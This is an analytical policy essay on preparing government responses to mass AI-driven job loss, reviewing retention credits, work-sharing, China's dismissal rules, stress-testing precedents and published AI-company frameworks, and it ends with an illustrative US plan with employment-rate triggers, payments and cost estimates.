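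Retention credits pay firms that keep their staff. The largest American scheme of this kind, the Paycheck Protection Program, lent money to small firms during the pandemic. As *Sailing through Troubled Waters* (2026) describes, the government forgave the loans if firms kept employment and wages close to their earlier levels for the next two to six months. David Autor and colleagues estimated that saving one job for a year cost the program roughly $170,000 to $260,000, because most of the money went to firms that would have kept their workers anyway.

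A credit would have to be very large to offset the low price of AI. For an employer to keep the clerk at $30 an hour when software costs $4, the government would have to pay the employer $26 an hour, or about $54,000 a year. For 95 million workers, that would cost $5.1 trillion a year, or 16 percent of GDP. If the government instead gave the $26 to the clerk and the software did the work, she would keep 87 percent of her pay and have her days free.

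### Sharing, reserving and creating jobs

A shorter working week would spread the remaining work among more people. If every job takes 40 hours a week and unemployment would otherwise reach 60 percent, everyone who has a job today could keep one by working about 17 hours a week. At 80 percent unemployment, the week would be about 8 hours. If hourly pay stayed the same, the average wage of $83,000 would fall to about $35,000 in the first case and $17,000 in the second, so many households would still need public payments.

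Past cuts in working hours have done little to raise employment. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer found no clear increase in jobs from France's 35-hour week, and Jennifer Hunt found none from shorter hours in German industry, where hourly wages rose to make up for the lost time. Two part-time workers also need twice as much training as one full-time worker, and unemployed people may lack the skills to take over the freed hours, as a bookkeeper would if a hospital cut its surgeons' hours.

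The law can also reserve jobs for people. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its filling stations still employ attendants, and drivers pay for them. But someone who charges an electric car at home doesn't need an attendant. A rule that protects one task can therefore lose its effect when a new technology makes the task unnecessary.

A government could hire people or subsidise jobs in particular services instead of guaranteeing everyone a job. Cheng and Schaal suggest education and elder care, and mention a South Korean programme that provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. The United States has about 3.2 million public school teachers and 5 million care workers. Halving class sizes and doubling the number of care workers would create about 8 million jobs, less than a tenth of the 95 million lost at the lower end of the planning case.

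### What China has asked its firms to do

China is trying to spread AI quickly without large layoffs. Mint's *China Wants Its Companies to Embrace AI* reports that some of the country's biggest employers told a vice premier in 2025 that AI could eliminate at least 30 percent of their existing roles. Late that year, the labour ministry told firms, especially technology companies with young workforces, not to dismiss people as they adopted AI. Officials now ask employers to explain layoffs and sometimes to prove that AI wasn't the reason.

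A technology company in Hangzhou gave a quality supervisor's work to AI and offered him another role with a 40 percent pay cut. When he refused, the company fired him, and a court ordered it to pay him about $38,000. In Beijing, an arbitration panel ruled for a dismissed worker who had collected map data for 15 years. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in circumstances that neither side could foresee, but the panel decided that adopting AI doesn't qualify because it is a firm's own choice, as CafeF's *Trung Quốc ra phán quyết lịch sử* explains.

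In October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with 18 further measures. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes an "unemployment buffer period", in which firms introducing AI on a large scale would warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other jobs. Officials are to be cautious about introducing AI in industries that employ many people, and to introduce it first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. The guidelines set no general obligations or deadlines for firms, according to EFE's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026).

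It is too early to tell whether protection from dismissal will save many jobs. The Hangzhou payment was about ten months' salary, which a firm with cheap AI could recover in roughly a year. Such protection also doesn't help people who have never had a job. Human-resources managers told Mint that their companies had become less willing to hire inexperienced workers.

### The costs of delay

*Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an Economist editorial published by Hindustan Times, argues against slowing AI because it could make people richer and help cure diseases. It favors taxing unusually high profits, land and natural resources instead. Slowing AI could cause many deaths by delaying new treatments. About 60 million people die each year, so if those treatments would prevent 1 percent of deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths.

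A tax on replacing bookkeepers wouldn't directly delay a cancer drug, though it would leave AI companies with less money for research. A general limit on AI or computing power would affect both bookkeeping jobs and drug research. A government that wants to protect jobs should therefore target particular uses of AI and avoid restricting medical research.

Delay also reduces the money available to compensate workers. If the American economy would otherwise grow by 15 percent in a year, postponing that growth for a year would cost about $5 trillion, more than a $12,000 basic income for every resident would. If the government could collect enough of the extra output, it would do better to allow automation and pay people. Delay makes more sense if the government can't yet collect the money or get payments to people in time.

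If one country slows the replacement of workers, others may not. If it taxes accounting software heavily, its firms can buy accounting services from a country that doesn't, and the local accountants lose their jobs anyway. A government can tax imported goods at the border, but work that arrives over the internet is harder to tax. Care, in-person teaching and building work are easier to protect because customers need someone nearby. Cheng and Schaal expect countries to adopt AI at different speeds and grow further apart as a result, so governments will be reluctant to slow down alone.

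### Which tools would still work

| Tool | While most people have jobs | At 60 to 80 percent unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary automation tax | Gives people time to change occupation | Few occupations left to enter |
| Steering technology | Can raise demand for workers | Can improve the remaining jobs, but can't replace most lost pay |
| Short-time work | Saves some jobs in a recession | Little use, because the lost hours won't return |
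| Retention credits | Save some jobs at a high cost | Cost about as much as paying people directly |
| Notice and limits on dismissal | Give workers time to prepare | Help only people who still have jobs |
| Shorter working week | Has created few jobs so far | Could share out the remaining work, with income support |
| Reserved jobs | Protect chosen occupations | Still work if the law requires hours of human work |
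| Public jobs in care and teaching | Employ people who can't find other work | Still work if the government can tax capital |

Public jobs and jobs reserved for people last longest because they can continue even when a machine would be cheaper. Voters are more likely to keep paying for a human nursery teacher than for a human tax clerk.

The other tools are most useful before unemployment gets that high, when each year of delay lets about 4 million Americans retire on a pension instead of being laid off.

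## A plan made in advance for 60 to 80 percent unemployment

Nobody knows whether most jobs will disappear, but a government can decide in advance how it would respond. Banks and health services plan this way for crises they can't forecast. The most useful preparations, such as a payment register and a source of tax revenue other than wages, would help whether jobs disappeared in a boom, in a financial crisis or gradually over thirty years.

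### Planning without a forecast

Planners often start with a scenario, a detailed account of something that could happen. They then use stress tests to work out whether an institution would survive it, and exercises in which officials act out their response and look for gaps. Governments can also draft laws and choose the conditions that would trigger a response beforehand, so they have less to decide during the emergency.

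A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backwards to what would cause it. For example, one could calculate how far unemployment would have to rise to use up the $64.9 billion that American states were expected to hold for unemployment insurance. Six months of benefits cost about $17,000 a person, so the money would cover 3.8 million extra claimants, ignoring new contributions. If every newly unemployed person claimed, it would run out once unemployment rose from 4 to about 6 percent. If only a quarter claimed, it would last until unemployment reached about 13 percent, but only because most of the newly unemployed received no benefits. In some states, fewer than 13 percent of unemployed people receive benefits even now, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*.

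In early 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups against a recession worse than most forecasters expected. Ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The regulators published the result for each bank, and nine of the ten covered their shortfalls without new public funds.

But unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, higher than the 8.9 percent in the severe scenario that regulators used to test banks. A more serious miss came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed after interest rates rose sharply. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had assumed that short-term rates would stay near zero, and the bank had grown so fast that the rules did not yet require it to take the test. Unemployment in recent scenarios has peaked at about 10 percent, so regulators have not tested banks against anything close to 60 to 80 percent.

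In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, Britain's rehearsal for a flu pandemic. It showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Officials then drafted an emergency bill. When COVID-19 arrived, the draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020.

In 2024, a public inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its plan assumed that a flu virus would spread whatever the government did, so it included little on mass testing or lockdowns. Officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from the exercise. They also had no plan to support people's incomes, so the Treasury had to design the furlough scheme in a few days. The draft law was useful because it gave ministers powers they would need in almost any epidemic, but the parts of the plan that depended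 on the virus being flu failed.

Researchers have begun to run similar exercises about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, executives and researchers responded to an imagined crisis caused by AGI. A game typically lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. In nearly every game, players warned that people could lose their jobs much faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They found no easy answer to competition with China, since the United States could lose influence if it adopted AI slowly but face unrest at home if it moved quickly.

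The games can't show how likely any of this is, because the designers chose the crisis. They are better evidence of which decisions experienced people would struggle to make in a hurry. RAND recommends that Congress authorise emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a set threshold.

### How far the published plans go

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed of the recent plans from AI companies. It covers the United States and has three levels, based mainly on the unemployment rate.

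| Unemployment | Main proposals | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles | How much to put in the accounts |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, monthly relief for people whose benefits have run out | How to regulate the pace of layoffs |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone, more public jobs, new taxes | Which taxes and payments to use, and how large they should be |

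Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the highest level. It lists candidates, including a basic income, public wealth funds, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but gives no amounts or rates. It also doesn't specify which historical peak it means. American unemployment reached 15 percent in 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933, so the country could spend a long time between the second and third levels.

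The framework is more useful on how to move from one level to the next. Anthropic warns that measures tying income to a job can help in a temporary slump but do harm if the jobs never return, so it expects to phase some of them out. From the second level onwards, it would also support rules to slow layoffs, provided they applied to every firm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $350 million of the company's money, with $200 million for trials and other policy research and $150 million for a fellowship programme. This money might help fill the gaps in the third level, but it does not provide income support.

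Using the unemployment rate as the trigger is a bigger problem. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out that people may leave the labour force or never enter it, so the rate would rise late and understate the damage. In the planning case, if nine in ten jobless people stopped looking for work, unemployment would reach 10 percent only when 53 percent of today's labour force had no job. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, pay and labour's share of income, but doesn't set thresholds for them.

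*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two Google DeepMind economists, evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Durability is the most relevant to a plan made in advance, because a policy that works well at 10 percent unemployment may fail at 60 percent. A durable policy still needs a budget, a starting date and an agency to run it.

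A DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method to assess 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without labour. It recommends building a plan around a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. Such a tax would pay out more as people lost their wages, without a new law, but in the extreme case it would cost only slightly less than paying every adult.

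In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is a good argument for repairing existing programmes, but they might not be enough. In July, Equitable Growth had concluded that sweeping job losses would require more than unemployment insurance. An earlier Equitable Growth piece (2026) drew lessons from an American scheme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The scheme failed to reach many of them. The piece called for fast help on the same scale as the disruption and better training for jobs in demand, but in the planning case there might be few such jobs.

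Other plans also become less effective as unemployment rises. OpenAI suggests trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, but sharing out the remaining work at 60 percent unemployment would require a week of about 17 hours. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) proposes brakes on automation, among other measures, but brakes help most while displaced workers have other occupations to enter. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* addresses unprecedented job losses, but in scenarios where AI does not end most human work.

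### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments have started to monitor AI's effect on jobs and offer some training, but have made few plans to replace lost incomes. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to create a research hub to study AI's effects on work and prepare for a range of scenarios. Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, and a plan to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In October, China's cabinet published its guidelines on protecting workers. Singapore has gone further than most in replacing income. It pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose a low- or middle-income job, whatever the cause of the loss.

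New York added a question about automation to the form that firms must file before a mass layoff. In the first year or so, hardly any firms said automation was a cause. Firms may not know how much AI contributed to a decision, or may not want to admit it, so a plan triggered by their explanations might never take effect.

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several bills that members of the US Congress have introduced. All were still proposals at the time.

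| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Senator Ron Wyden | Pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5% |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Senator Mark Kelly | Tax digital advertising at 5%, excess profits at 50%, and AI use |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax AI use at a rate that rises with unemployment, and spend the money on creating jobs |
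| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley | Make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI |

Wyden's bill includes a trigger and would help in an ordinary recession. If unemployment rose steadily from 4 to 60 percent over three years, it would pass 8.5 percent after about three months. But the first people to lose their jobs would run out of benefits after a year, while unemployment was still rising.

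### When the plan should start

The following illustrative plan for the United States draws on the proposals and evidence above. No government has adopted it, and a government would need to test its thresholds before doing so.

The plan uses the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, which has recently been about 80 percent, to avoid the problems with the unemployment rate. The unemployment rates in the table assume that jobs disappear evenly across age groups and that nobody stops looking for work. The last two columns assume that the employment rate falls steadily.

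| Level | Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | Equivalent unemployment rate | Reached if the losses take 3 years | Reached if the losses take 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 6% | After 2 months | After 1 year |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | After 4 months | After 3 years |
| 3 | 70% | 16% | After 8 months | After 6 years |
| 4 | 60% | 28% | After 15 months | After 13 years |
| Planning case, lower end | 33% | 60% | After 3 years | After 30 years |

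At Level 1, the government would start offering wage insurance and test its payment system. At Level 2, it would extend unemployment benefits. At Level 3, it would start regular payments to every adult, and at Level 4, it would make them permanent.

Each level would start when the three-month average of the employment rate crossed its threshold. Averaging delays the signal by about a month but prevents many false alarms. The employment rate fell to about 75 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. It briefly fell just below 70 percent in April 2020, but the three-month average stayed above that level, so the pandemic would have triggered Level 2 but not Level 3.

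False alarms matter because some of the steps are expensive. Paying every adult $1,000 costs $270 billion, so three unnecessary monthly payments would cost about $810 billion. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a sensitive trigger based on a half-point rise in the unemployment rate. It went off in 2024, but no recession followed. A rule like that would suit Level 1, where a false alarm would cost little.

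The baseline should also stay fixed at 80 percent. The basic rule for Extended Benefits, an American programme from 1970, requires a state's insured unemployment rate to be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than its average in the same season of the previous two years. If unemployment rose very high and stayed there, it would soon stop counting as an increase, and the extra benefits could end. The insured rate also leaves out people whose regular benefits have run out, which makes conditions look better than they are.

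Other figures could give an earlier warning. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on how firms use AI and on how workers move between jobs. Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg find that AI is likely to affect wages before it affects employment. But average pay could mislead a government, since it may keep rising until shortly before it collapses. Better signals would be pay for new staff in the most exposed occupations, hours worked, and the number of young people hired. A sharp fall in any two of these could trigger Level 1 early.

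### An illustrative plan

| When | Action | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | Publish faster figures on employment, hours, hiring and AI use | Bureau of Labor Statistics and Census Bureau |
| Before the shock | Watch the triggers and run a yearly exercise | A new tracking unit that reports to Congress |
| Before the shock | Keep a register of residents and bank accounts, and collect monthly pay records | Treasury and Social Security Administration |
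| Before the shock | Test banks, insurers and benefit systems against 60% unemployment | Federal Reserve, insurance regulators and Labor Department |
| Before the shock | Pass the payment law, start a low national consumption tax and a public wealth fund, and limit automated force | Congress |
| First month after Level 3 | Pay every adult $1,000 and suspend job-search rules | Treasury and Labor Department |
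| First month after Level 3 | Keep people insured if they lose health cover with their job | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services |
| First month after Level 3 | Pause foreclosures on federally backed mortgages | Federal housing agencies |
| First month after Level 3 | Lend to sound banks that are short of cash | Federal Reserve |
| First year | Add a temporary supplement based on former pay | Treasury |
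| First year | Replace part of the tax revenue that states have lost | Treasury |
| First year | Raise taxes on capital and consumption when output allows | Treasury, at rates Congress has already set |
| First year | Hire more people in care and teaching | States and school districts, with federal money |
| First year | Hear appeals against refused payments | An independent benefits tribunal |
| Permanently, from Level 4 | Link the basic payment to national output, with a minimum that follows the cost of living | Social Security Administration |
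| Permanently, from Level 4 | Pay the fund's income to residents as a legal right | An independent fund board |
| Permanently, from Level 4 | Offer young people without jobs training and useful roles | State education departments |
| Permanently, from Level 4 | Review the whole plan every two years | Congress |

Because the first payment is the same for everyone, it could arrive about ten months after job losses began in the three-year case, when unemployment was about 20 percent. In the earlier example, where Congress had no law ready, unemployment had reached 32 percent by then.

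Under the supplement described earlier, which shrinks to zero over three years, someone who had earned $83,000 would begin with an extra $35,500 a year. If 95 million people lost their jobs at an even pace over three years, they would be receiving an average of about $17,750 each at the end. The yearly cost at that point would be

$3.2 trillion for the basic payment + $1.7 trillion for the supplement = $4.9 trillion

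or about 15 percent of today's GDP. Paying children the same basic amount would add another $0.9 trillion.

The tax would probably be the hardest part for Congress, because voters would pay it before they saw any need for it. A 1 percent consumption tax would raise little, but it would make the government build the offices, software and rules it would need to raise the rate later. Congress could repeal any of these laws, but a law already in force would have an advantage over a new one, because opponents would need a majority to stop the payments.

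### Three ways the jobs could disappear

The plan is relatively easy to pay for in a boom. Suppose unemployment reaches 60 percent in three years while GDP grows by 15 percent a year. GDP would then be about 50 percent larger, and $4.9 trillion would be only about 10 percent of it. Even if output held steady, a tax of about 38 percent on owners' income would cover existing programmes and the new payments in the earlier example.

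The danger in a boom is that the government never collects the money. Profits and share prices would be at record highs, so the economy would look healthy to anyone who hadn't lost a job, and the owners of AI companies would have far more to spend on lobbying. Tax increases that Congress had already approved would be most valuable in a boom. The government would also have to raise the basic payment as output grew, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests.

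A financial crisis would reverse the order of some steps. In the earlier example, weak spending cut output from $100 to $59. Suppose the government then borrows $15 and pays it to people who spend 90 cents of each dollar. That adds $13.50 to spending at first, and output recovers to

(30 + 13.50) / 0.51 = $85

If the government instead takes the $15 from owners, they cut their own spending by $6, and output recovers only to

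(30 + 7.50) / 0.51 = $74

The government should therefore borrow first and raise taxes once output has recovered. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act could raise taxes too early, because its tax rate would rise with unemployment even in a slump. A better design would use employment to decide when payments start, and output or profits to decide when taxes rise.

Borrowing may be difficult just when it is most useful. Anthropic notes that if job losses came with continued inflation or a fiscal crisis, the government would have to favour reforms that need no new spending, such as mandatory private insurance or changes to regulations. Those could not replace the wages of 95 million people. The full plan would cost $4.9 trillion, about 70 percent of all federal spending in 2025. The Federal Reserve could buy government bonds, but this could cause inflation if shops and factories couldn't meet the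 demand. A payment law would also need a cheaper version for when borrowing is difficult. Paying every adult $500 a month would cost $1.6 trillion a year. The $500 would pay for food but, in most places, would not cover rent.

If millions of people stopped paying their mortgages during the pause on foreclosures, banks and other lenders could run short of cash, so the pause and the Federal Reserve's loans would have to start together. Loans can't save a bank that has lost all its capital, so the government would have to take over such banks or put new capital into them, as many governments did in 2008. The stress tests in the plan would show in advance which banks were most at risk.

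Slow job losses could do as much harm as fast ones without looking like an emergency. If the losses took 30 years and nine in ten jobless people stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would not reach the 8.5 percent trigger in Wyden's bill until about the 24th year. By then, only 32 percent of adults would have jobs. The plan's trigger counts everyone without a job, so payments would start after about six years.

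In this version, most workers would keep their jobs until they retired, so the supplement and the foreclosure pause would matter little. Young people who had never worked would need the basic payment and the training. The wealth fund would have more time to grow. If the government deposited 1 percent of GDP a year for 30 years and the investments grew four percentage points a year faster than GDP, the fund would reach 56 percent of GDP. Spending 3 percent of the fund each year would give every resident about $1,600 a year in today's terms, or about a seventh of the basic payment.

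The slow version is also the hardest to defend politically. By the sixth year, four Congresses would have had a chance to lower the threshold or argue that people didn't want to work any more. Publishing the employment rate every month would make that harder, but it would not stop a majority determined to save the money.

| Step | Fast loss, booming output | Fast loss, financial crisis | Slow loss, falling participation |
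|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on the employment rate | Works | Works | Works, while an unemployment trigger could be decades late |
| Register and basic payment | Work | Work, perhaps with a smaller payment | Work |
| Health cover without a job | Works | Works | Works |
| Taxes that don't depend on wages | Raise them at once | Raise them after output recovers | Raise them gradually |
| Jobs in care and teaching | Work | Work if the government can borrow | Work, mainly for young people |
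| Supplement based on former pay | Needed | Needed, but may be unaffordable | Few people need it |
| Pause on foreclosures | Helps for some months | Essential, with loans to banks | Little use |
| Public wealth fund | Too small to matter much | Too small, and may lose value | Useful after decades |

The measures in the first four rows belong in all three versions, although the timing of the tax increases and the size of the payment differ. They are the best place to start if a government has time for only part of the plan. Public jobs would belong in all three too, except that a state that has just lost much of its tax revenue could not create them without federal money.

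### Whether planning for it wastes effort or causes alarm

One objection to this plan is that 60 percent unemployment may never happen, while officials have plenty of likely problems to work on. Economists who expect large job losses usually expect far smaller ones than this. Daron Acemoglu, long sceptical about how much AI will raise productivity, said in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) that 10 percent job displacement within a decade was likely. Windfall Trust reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace just over 9 percent of American workers over a ten-year transition.

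But 9 percent of the labour force is 15 million people, and many of the same preparations would help them. Pay records and a modern benefit system would have been useful in the pandemic, when unemployment fraud cost the United States at least $100 billion. Better systems that cost $10 billion would pay for themselves if they prevented a tenth of the fraud in one similar emergency. According to the Windfall Trust's summary, Dynan and colleagues favour policies that would make sense in several scenarios, including a limited, modernised programme for displaced workers and public purchases of company shares.

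Most of the steps needed only in the extreme case are cheap to prepare. Drafting a payment law takes a small team of lawyers and economists, and an exercise could be as short as one of RAND's two-hour games. The large costs would arise only if employment fell far enough to trigger the plan's higher levels. The consumption tax and the wealth fund are exceptions because both would have to start early. A government that thought the extreme case very unlikely could reasonably keep them small.

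A public plan could cause the slump it is meant to prevent, because workers who expected to lose their jobs soon might save more and buy less. The 2009 bank stress tests are some evidence against this, since markets became calmer after regulators published a severe scenario and the weaknesses of named banks. People also knew by then that the government would help banks that fell short. A plan for mass unemployment could reassure workers in the same way by stating how much they would receive. Many are already worried. In a poll described by CBS News, nearly 80 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI.

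Secrecy also has drawbacks. The British government didn't officially publish its report on Exercise Cygnus until October 2020, four years after the exercise, so outsiders had little chance to press ministers about the recommendations they hadn't finished carrying out.

The more serious risk is that a government writes a plan and then treats the problem as solved. The yearly exercise should use the real payment system, for example by sending one dollar to each of a million randomly chosen residents and publishing how many received it. This test would cost $1 million plus administration, and would show who was missing from the register while there was still time to find them.
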